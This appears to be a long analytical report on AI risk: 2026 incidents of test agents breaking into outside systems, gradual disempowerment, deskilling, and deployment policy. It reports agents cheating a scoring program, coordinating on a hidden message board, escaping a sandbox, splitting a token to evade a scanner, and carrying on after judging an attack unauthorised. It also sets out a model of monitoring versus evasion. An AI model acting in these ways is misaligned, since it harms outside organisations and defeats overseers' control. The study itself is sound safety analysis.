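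METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. So copies can organise themselves without instructions, which Karnofsky's argument requires. But they sometimes did it badly, and OpenAI describes some agents that got in each other's way, others that refused to take part, and a few that acted to stop the transfer of private data. Their common aim was a test score, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they worked hard to deceive the scoring program.

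A team inside OpenAI had noticed some unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp how serious it was. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later the company announced that its models were responsible. It locked the research model away, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and required its stronger models' written reasoning to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

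Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest cases dated from April, and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. However, a Claude model might overlook the same problems as the models it was checking.

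The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the same abilities under controlled conditions. Bengio and colleagues report its 2025 results on the steps an AI would need to copy itself and keep running. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other steps. OpenAI cites a more recent evaluation by the institute, in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complicated cyber operations. These tests measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show what it would do unprompted.

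### Faulty tests or a warning

One explanation for the incidents is that the companies ran careless tests. This fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, since Claude had instructions to attack systems it had been told were simulated. OpenAI also told its models to attack software, and it switched off protections that its customers' versions have. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI calculates that its usual monitoring, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

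The other reading is that the models themselves have a problem. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an online commentary, argues that the company still treats the problem as more ordinary than it is. OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, rather than being connected by mistake, and kept going for days. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on, in one case after another agent told them to go ahead. Cheating and unauthorised communication had also become more common during the model's training, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Gan, an expert Chan quotes in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, thinks people should expect this from a system that receives a goal and decides for itself how to reach it.

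Both readings of OpenAI's incident are partly right. Missing safeguards explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why the agents tried. The hundredfold reduction is only partly reassuring. If one agent in ten attacked infrastructure without the normal set-up, one in 1,000 might still do so with it, or about one of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board. Part of the reduction also came from instructions, which protect people only while the model follows them.

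These incidents happened in tests inside AI companies. No customer had given the agents any access, and the models customers were using had protections that the tests lacked. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that selling AI more widely leads to attacks. But they do show that withholding a permission may not contain a model that can break the software enforcing it. OpenAI's agents had to get through several barriers before they reached anyone else's systems, and an agent that a bank had installed in its own network would already be past most of them.

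## How reliance on AI weakens human correction

A bank that finds a misaligned agent in its network can switch it off if the bank can work without it. But if the agent has approved loans and screened payments for ten years, and the people who used to do this have retired, switching it off would stop the bank's business. The managers would then have a strong reason to try a smaller remedy, even if they suspected it wouldn't be enough.

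Such reliance on AI could lead to a passive loss of control without any misaligned superintelligence, or it could leave people unable to stop a misaligned superintelligence that appeared later. The second outcome requires less reliance, because people only have to be too slow or too reluctant to correct the system when it matters.

### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

The fullest argument for the first outcome comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that AI could permanently deprive people of influence even if it improved steadily and never plotted against anyone. They make six claims:

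1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts, such as voting, and through the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
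5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one spreads. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

People use what Kulveit and colleagues call explicit control when they deliberately vote, strike, boycott companies or choose what to buy. This kind of control is easy to see. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government that wants tax revenue needs healthy, educated workers, so it has a reason to build schools even if its ministers don't care about children. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey. People tend to overlook implicit control because every society so far has had it.

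The economy depends on people in a similar way. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. People grow, ship and serve the coffee that others buy, and the buyers have money mainly because they work too. If AI did all the work, wages would no longer give people a say in what the economy produces.

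The third claim needs more support, because some explicit control doesn't depend on work. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why a government would stop listening to people who can still vote it out.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. If workers strike or emigrate in large numbers, it soon runs short of money. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises $200 billion a year, $180 billion of it in equal shares from five AI companies. A general strike would now cost it little, but losing one company would cost it $36 billion, more than all its citizens pay. When voters ask for a strict law on AI and a company threatens to move abroad, ministers have a new reason to side with the company.

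Rulers have always needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people sometimes refuse orders. Automated forces might never refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. Ministers may rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and elections could continue but change very little.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which provide their citizens with free schooling and health care. Saudi Arabia is a better example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since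 its citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in how the country is run.

Norway is a counterexample. It grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

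### What jobs and wages show so far

If AI were already displacing people on this scale, it should show up in employment and pay. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

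AI may therefore be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, though other causes could explain much of the decline. Even a small effect on beginners would matter for human correction, because today's beginners would later be the people who know how to do the work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, possibly years before AI can.

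Pay and benefits for US employees were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been slowly falling for decades before chatbots were in use, so AI can't explain most of the fall. Most of the income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners, who are also people. The figure therefore shows income shifting from workers to owners, which is a different problem from AI displacing people.

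### Ownership and redistribution

If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits even when nobody has a job, and governments can tax those profits and share out the revenue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar argument in defence of "A-corps", its proposed legal entities through which AI systems could accumulate resources. It answers the objection that A-corps would hasten disempowerment by arguing that governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that people would still vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxes may distort the behaviour of AI less than that of people, because AI may have no interest in leisure.

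Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might grow richer through ownership or redistribution, but doubt that this would preserve their influence. Under redistribution, the government would no longer need people's taxes, while people would rely on it for income that it could threaten to withhold. On ownership, they cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

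People could even lose most of their influence while getting richer. Suppose people control 99% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while AI systems control the other 1% and their wealth grows by 20%. After about 34 years, people would be five times as rich but control only half of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

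The example applies only if AI systems control wealth that no person can reclaim. Shareholders can dismiss a human chief executive, and could dismiss an AI one too if the law kept ownership with people. The aristocrats also lost their power to other people, so their history is better evidence that power will concentrate among a few owners than that it will pass to machines.

The argument about redistribution has a similar weakness. Pensioners in rich democracies live largely on state payments and do little paid work, yet politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners are protected by a working population that expects to grow old. That is plausible, so nobody yet knows how much of people's political power comes from their work and how much from their votes. *How to Count AIs* assumes that votes will remain effective,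 which Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

### Harms that accumulate

Reliance on AI could also end in societal collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

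In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake images and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A world with stable economies and trusted governments might have withstood the same blackout.

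Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is also evidence of resilience. Kasirzadeh does not fully explain why recovery would be impossible in the scenario. The account of weakened institutions is more convincing than the claim that collapse would be irreversible. If institutions were weakened in this way, a misaligned superintelligence would face much less organised opposition and could cause the final shock itself.

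### What it costs to switch AI off

Suppose officials think there is a probability $p$ that a system will cause a loss $L$, and that switching it off would cost $C$. Switching it off is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If an AI system might cause a $1 trillion loss and switching it off would cost $1 billion, officials should switch it off once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%. If the economy has come to rely on the system and switching it off would cost $100 billion, they should wait until the probability exceeds 10%. The system is equally dangerous in both cases, but its critics need much stronger evidence in the second. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible would put the loss far above $1 trillion and act at a much lower probability. But officials may doubt that prediction, while the cost of switching the system off will be clear to everyone.

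An AI system becomes harder to give up as people lose the skills and equipment they would need to manage without it. If a bank needs three years to train new loan officers, and the developer of its AI agent promises a fix in six months, the bank will wait for the fix.

Users may also object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults become attached too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model whose flattery it had corrected that spring, with a newer one. Many users protested, some because they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. The episode shows that users will protest the loss of a particular model even when they can have a more capable one. OpenAI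 had no urgent safety reason to keep the old model offline, so the episode doesn't show that it would restore a dangerous one.

The companies that sell AI have the most to lose from a shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues note that future profits already give AI developers an incentive to oppose some regulation. Jedlička expects their employees, suppliers and other dependants to join them in a political bloc of "AI-loyalists".

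### Whether people keep their skills

The most direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

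After the centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The doctors therefore still practised without AI, which makes the fall more worrying if AI caused it. But differences in the patients or the time of year could also explain a difference between two three-month periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

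A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors performed about as well afterwards as before, so AI had helped them only while they were using it.

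The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI. It is still uncertain whether months of AI assistance make doctors worse. Neither study examined doctors who had learned with AI from the start and never worked without it, but a hospital would depend on such doctors after decades of reliance.

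Even people who still have the skill to correct AI can fail to do so because they accept its suggestions too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker among experts doing their usual work, and the four studies that found no bias all tested such experts.

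In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people recruited online extracted emissions figures from ten tables in company reports, with suggestions from an AI. A sample that large can measure small differences precisely, but it doesn't change the fact that the participants will never use the figures and have little reason to look closely. A grid operator has much more reason to, but one who checks hundreds of suggestions a day and almost never finds a mistake may end up paying about as much attention as an online worker.

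### Whether oversight keeps up with AI that builds AI

AI companies face a special version of this problem because they increasingly use AI to build the next AI and check it for faults. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has built a mathematical model of whether people would keep control. It divides the AI labour used to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work counts as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to make the next systems uncooperative too.

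| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $q_u$ | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% at the start |
| $q_c$ | Cooperative share, $1-q_u$ | 95% at the start |
| $q_h$ | Human labour divided by AI labour | About 5 at the start, then shrinking |
| $k_{cu}$, $k_{hu}$ | Leakage: how often cooperative AI, or people, produce uncooperative AI by accident | 0.062 for both |
| $k_{uu}$ | How well uncooperative AI reproduces itself, compared with cooperative AI | 1 |
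| $O_{\text{fix}}$ | Share of misbehaviour that people or cooperative AI have found and fixed | 28% at the start |
| $\gamma$ | How quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years. The uncooperative share changes according to

$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q_u\right), \qquad F_u = (1-O_{\text{fix}})\,(k_{cu}q_c + k_{hu}q_h + k_{uu}q_u),$$

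where $F$ is all new AI labour and $F_u$ is the uncooperative part. The second equation adds up the uncooperative work that arises by accident and the work that reproduces itself, then removes the share that has been fixed.

That share depends on a race between monitoring and evasion. Let $b$ be the stock of problems found but not yet fixed, $s$ the stock of fixed problems, and $e$ the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. Then

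$$O_{\text{fix}} = \frac{s}{b+s+e},$$

and the three stocks change according to

$$e' = \frac{F_e}{F} - e, \qquad b' = \frac{F_m}{F} - (1+\rho)\,b, \qquad s' = \rho b - s.$$

People and cooperative AI produce new monitoring, $F_m$, and fix known problems at a rate $\rho$. New evasion, $F_e$, comes partly from uncooperative AI and partly from the systems' growing complexity, which makes them harder to watch even if none of them is hiding anything. Each stock also shrinks relative to the growing amount of AI labour, so oversight falls behind if it doesn't grow.

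With the central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. At that level, leakage raises the uncooperative work from 0.25 to about 0.30. The equations imply that only about 19% of misbehaviour is then fixed, which leaves 0.24. Fixing also destroys some work, leaving total output at about 0.96. Since 0.24 is a quarter of that, the share stops changing. EleutherAI regards any share above 10% as high risk.

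Halving the leakage from AI, monitoring about three times as much, or making repairs about six times as fast would each bring the share below 10%. Faster repairs alone can't push it much below 8%, because faults have to be found before they can be repaired. Making people more careful or better at monitoring hardly changes the long-run result, because human labour becomes a tiny part of the total. In this model, people keep control only if the AI they rely on for oversight is mostly cooperative.

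Observed misbehaviour gives some warning of how things will end. About 35% of the simulated futures end well. That share rises to 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour catches up with human labour, and falls to 29% among those where it is higher. However, for every future that ends well, there is another that looks almost the same but ends badly.

The 25% figure is not a forecast, because EleutherAI guessed several important inputs, including how much misbehaviour people currently notice. It also assumed that all of today's misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user, would spread to later systems. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5%. And the model holds policy fixed, so developers in it never respond to rising misbehaviour by slowing down or spending more on safety.

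### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička makes a similar criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Their scenarios include feedback that worsens the trend but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People who expect to lose their jobs or freedom resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won some limits on its use. Countries also differ in their laws and worker protections, so Jedlička expects several diverging paths instead of a single worldwide decline.

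Jedlička calls the most dramatic version of this a "social singularity", in which people would expect superintelligence so strongly that their reaction redirected AI development before superintelligence arrived. A widely believed prediction of human disempowerment could then help prevent that outcome.

The criticism is largely right, but it overstates what the scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots and wars, although they only speed up the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and stronger democratic institutions. They think limits on AI would mostly buy time, because firms would try to get around them and countries that rejected them might grow more powerful. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and the machine-breakers failed.

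The writers succeeded because the studios needed them. That need gave them the implicit control Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is strongest before AI can do the work. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would proceed smoothly to completion, but this reason weakens the longer people wait to resist.

Resistance offers less protection against a misaligned superintelligence than against gradual disempowerment, which would take years and leave time for many elections and strikes. A superintelligence might leave people only days to respond. Even if they still had their votes, wages and property, they could be unable to shut it down because nobody could run the power grid or the payment system without it.

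## How deployment can lower the risk

Years of use also give people time to find faults in AI and prepare for stronger systems. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI giving this as a reason for releasing its models in steps, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump, and practiced for that by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. For example, it withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system".

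If the policy works, faults appear while they can still do little damage, defenders have time to strengthen whatever an AI might attack, and voters and lawmakers see what AI can do. These benefits depend on people reporting the faults, developers correcting the causes, defenders installing their repairs before an attack, and lawmakers getting accurate accounts of what went wrong.

### From a fault to a repair

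A fault that appears in use makes the next system safer only if somebody notices it, the developer hears about it, the developer finds the cause, and the fix is ready before a more dangerous system arrives. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four happening is only about 24%.

When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, the fault was found and fixed quickly because millions of people could see it and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less visible case. A small number of staff were using a new model that could work alone for very long periods, and they saw behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one internal test, it was told to post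 its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the sealed environment it ran in) and posted them publicly on GitHub as well. Another time, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token in two and joined the halves when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows each whole job and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI then restored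 limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

This is good evidence for small, closely watched steps, though all of them took place inside the company. It also shows that withdrawing a model doesn't undo the spread of information that is already public. The GitHub post described a better way to train small language models. OpenAI soon closed the post, but rival researchers had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it.

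OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, a day before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In that case its first repair had failed. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared software service, OpenAI blocked a known route to administrator access and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had got back onto the internet and started a new board, with messages hidden in folder names. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught models to work in teams, which rebuilding the service couldn't change. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that another internal model later found a signing key left behind by earlier agents and used it to gain administrator access. *AI labs are facing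 an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat.

### Public use or testing

Most of the serious faults found in 2026 appeared in the companies' own tests and training, without customers involved. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists several that followed the Hugging Face incident. In July, for example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while making up practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

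| Fault | Where it appeared | Who noticed | From first known sign to repair or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Public use | Users and OpenAI | 2 to 3 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Tests inside OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 8 weeks |
| Claude's break-ins | Tests built by an outside partner | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| False tip to police | Practice tasks | Anthropic | At most 12 weeks |

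The four cases suggest that the public is best at finding faults that are common and easy to see. It didn't take widespread deployment to discover that OpenAI's agents would attack other companies. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies may find it easier to admit to a test that went wrong than to a product that did.

Public use also helped less directly. OpenAI's method of forecasting faults replays old conversations with a new model, so it needs records of real use, which a developer that had never had customers would lack. DEV Community puts the number of conversations at 1.3 million, from August 2025 to March 2026. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) credits the method with helping to find "calculator hacking" before release.

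Selling a model also gives a developer a reason to build safeguards for it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's public products already had safeguards that would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face, but its tests did not use them.

Outsiders also noticed things that the developers had missed or hadn't announced. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, traced crude hacking attempts against Canada's national library and archives in May and June, though it couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI. These outsiders found out because the agents had reached computers that other people were watching, not because they were customers, and that is a dangerous way to learn about a fault.

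Testing and limited internal use have taught developers more about dangerous behaviour than public release has. But public release has improved their tests and probably led to more safeguards.

### Small jobs before large ones

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. They expect people to adopt AI in steps, whether or not developers plan it that way, because a system has to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. A bank might let an AI sort its post, then draft letters to customers, and only years later approve loans. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at sorting the post, before the bank let it approve loans.

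They also expect adoption to be slow. A review in Jotwell explains their three stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation. Diffusion, the slowest stage, happens when many law firms adopt the tool, which requires them to change how they work and satisfy their regulators. Narayanan adds, in slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, that there is a big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

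The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Millions of people set up personal agents within weeks of their launch, but there is no sign of broad job displacement in employment figures so far. AI developers, whose models now write most of their code, have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. They are also the firms where a misaligned model could do the most lasting harm, so slow adoption elsewhere is only somewhat reassuring.

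Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, use slow adoption to explain why AI hasn't suddenly replaced office workers. They don't rely on it to protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. They have human attackers in mind, but an AI that acts without permission doesn't have to wait either, just as OpenAI's agents didn't need Hugging Face to decide to trust them.

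Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against attackers through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms spread through the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at releasing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone can download them, they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

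Some supporters of wide deployment think restriction is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore need ever wider powers over what people may publish and sell. If restriction delays the spread of these abilities by only a few months, they argue, the urgent job is to use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

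This argument is persuasive about ordinary hacking, and much of it carries over to misaligned AI, since repairing a flaw stops a rogue agent as well as a criminal. But software companies could learn from the worms because everyone survived them. Resilience is worth much less against a disaster that permanently removes people's control, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say governments have done little to build it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but she objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, in which case past technologies are a poor guide.

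### Keeping strong models inside

A developer could avoid exposing the public to its strongest models by using them only for its own work. It would then no longer get customer complaints about those models and would lose most outside scrutiny. The models would still be doing AI research, where a misaligned one could tamper with its successors. The developer's leaders might also gain great power over everyone else without the public knowing. In 2025, hardly any rules specifically addressed this kind of use.

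Holding models back also leaves most people unprepared for what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if society relies mainly on restriction, one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could suddenly expose people to these capabilities, and the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". A leak or theft of model weights could do the same.

Suppose the damage from a jump in publicly available AI grows with the square of its size. If $g$ months of progress arrive in $n$ equal steps, and society adapts fully after each one, the total damage is proportional to

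$$n\left(\frac{g}{n}\right)^2=\frac{g^2}{n}.$$

If damage rises with the square of a jump's size, twelve monthly steps do a twelfth of the damage of one twelve-month jump. The advantage disappears if damage rises only in proportion to the size of the jump. It also shrinks if people need longer than a month to adapt, because each step then arrives while society is still adjusting to the last. AI has been improving faster than most institutions change, so people probably do need longer. Small steps also wouldn't help if one of them produced a system that people couldn't contain.

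### The case of Mythos Preview

Some of the gap can be useful if defenders get the model first. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old, and another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before others had an equally capable model. It planned to test its new safeguards on a weaker model first.

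The independent developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. The main worry was human hackers, but the software repairs matter for misaligned AI too. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Somebody with a similar model and the right instructions might have found the flaw first.

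Flaws proved easier to find than to repair. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers had been repaired. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

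Over three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 2,100 may include minor flaws and companies can repair their own programs without going through volunteers. Still, they suggest that wide access to a fairly good model can do as much for defence as narrow access to the best one. After the attack on his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue has a commercial interest in broad access because his company's business depends on openly shared models, but the hospitals and schools that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about were not among Anthropic's launch partners either.

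Outsiders have had trouble checking how much the restriction achieved. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic withheld them because publishing a flaw before it was fixed would help attackers. This reason weakens with time, but VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* found that after five months the company had published only a small fraction of the findings, and that its figures were inconsistent.

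The restriction was also brief. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new version of Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 before release, partly with outside help, and was starting cautiously, so some harmless requests could also go to the weaker model. The safeguards may have become good enough in those eighteen days, but a company's own assurance is weak evidence of safety when it decides for itself whether a model is safe and earns money from releasing it.

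Defenders therefore had about nine weeks' head start. That was enough for a browser maker with paid staff, such as Mozilla, which repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. It was too short for most volunteers, and far too short for a hospital that updates its machines once a year. In October, Anthropic moved to three tiers of access to its models' strongest hacking abilities, and security professionals can apply for them. The tiers let defenders keep some of their advantage after the general release, as long as the checks on applicants work.

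### What the companies and governments changed

The summer's incidents changed what companies do. OpenAI tightened limits on its agents' internet access and on who can access its models' weights, moved tests into more isolated sandboxes, and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It also reorganised its incident response, which had been part of the problem in July. In the autumn, the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, and announced a pause in training a day after disclosing that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways.

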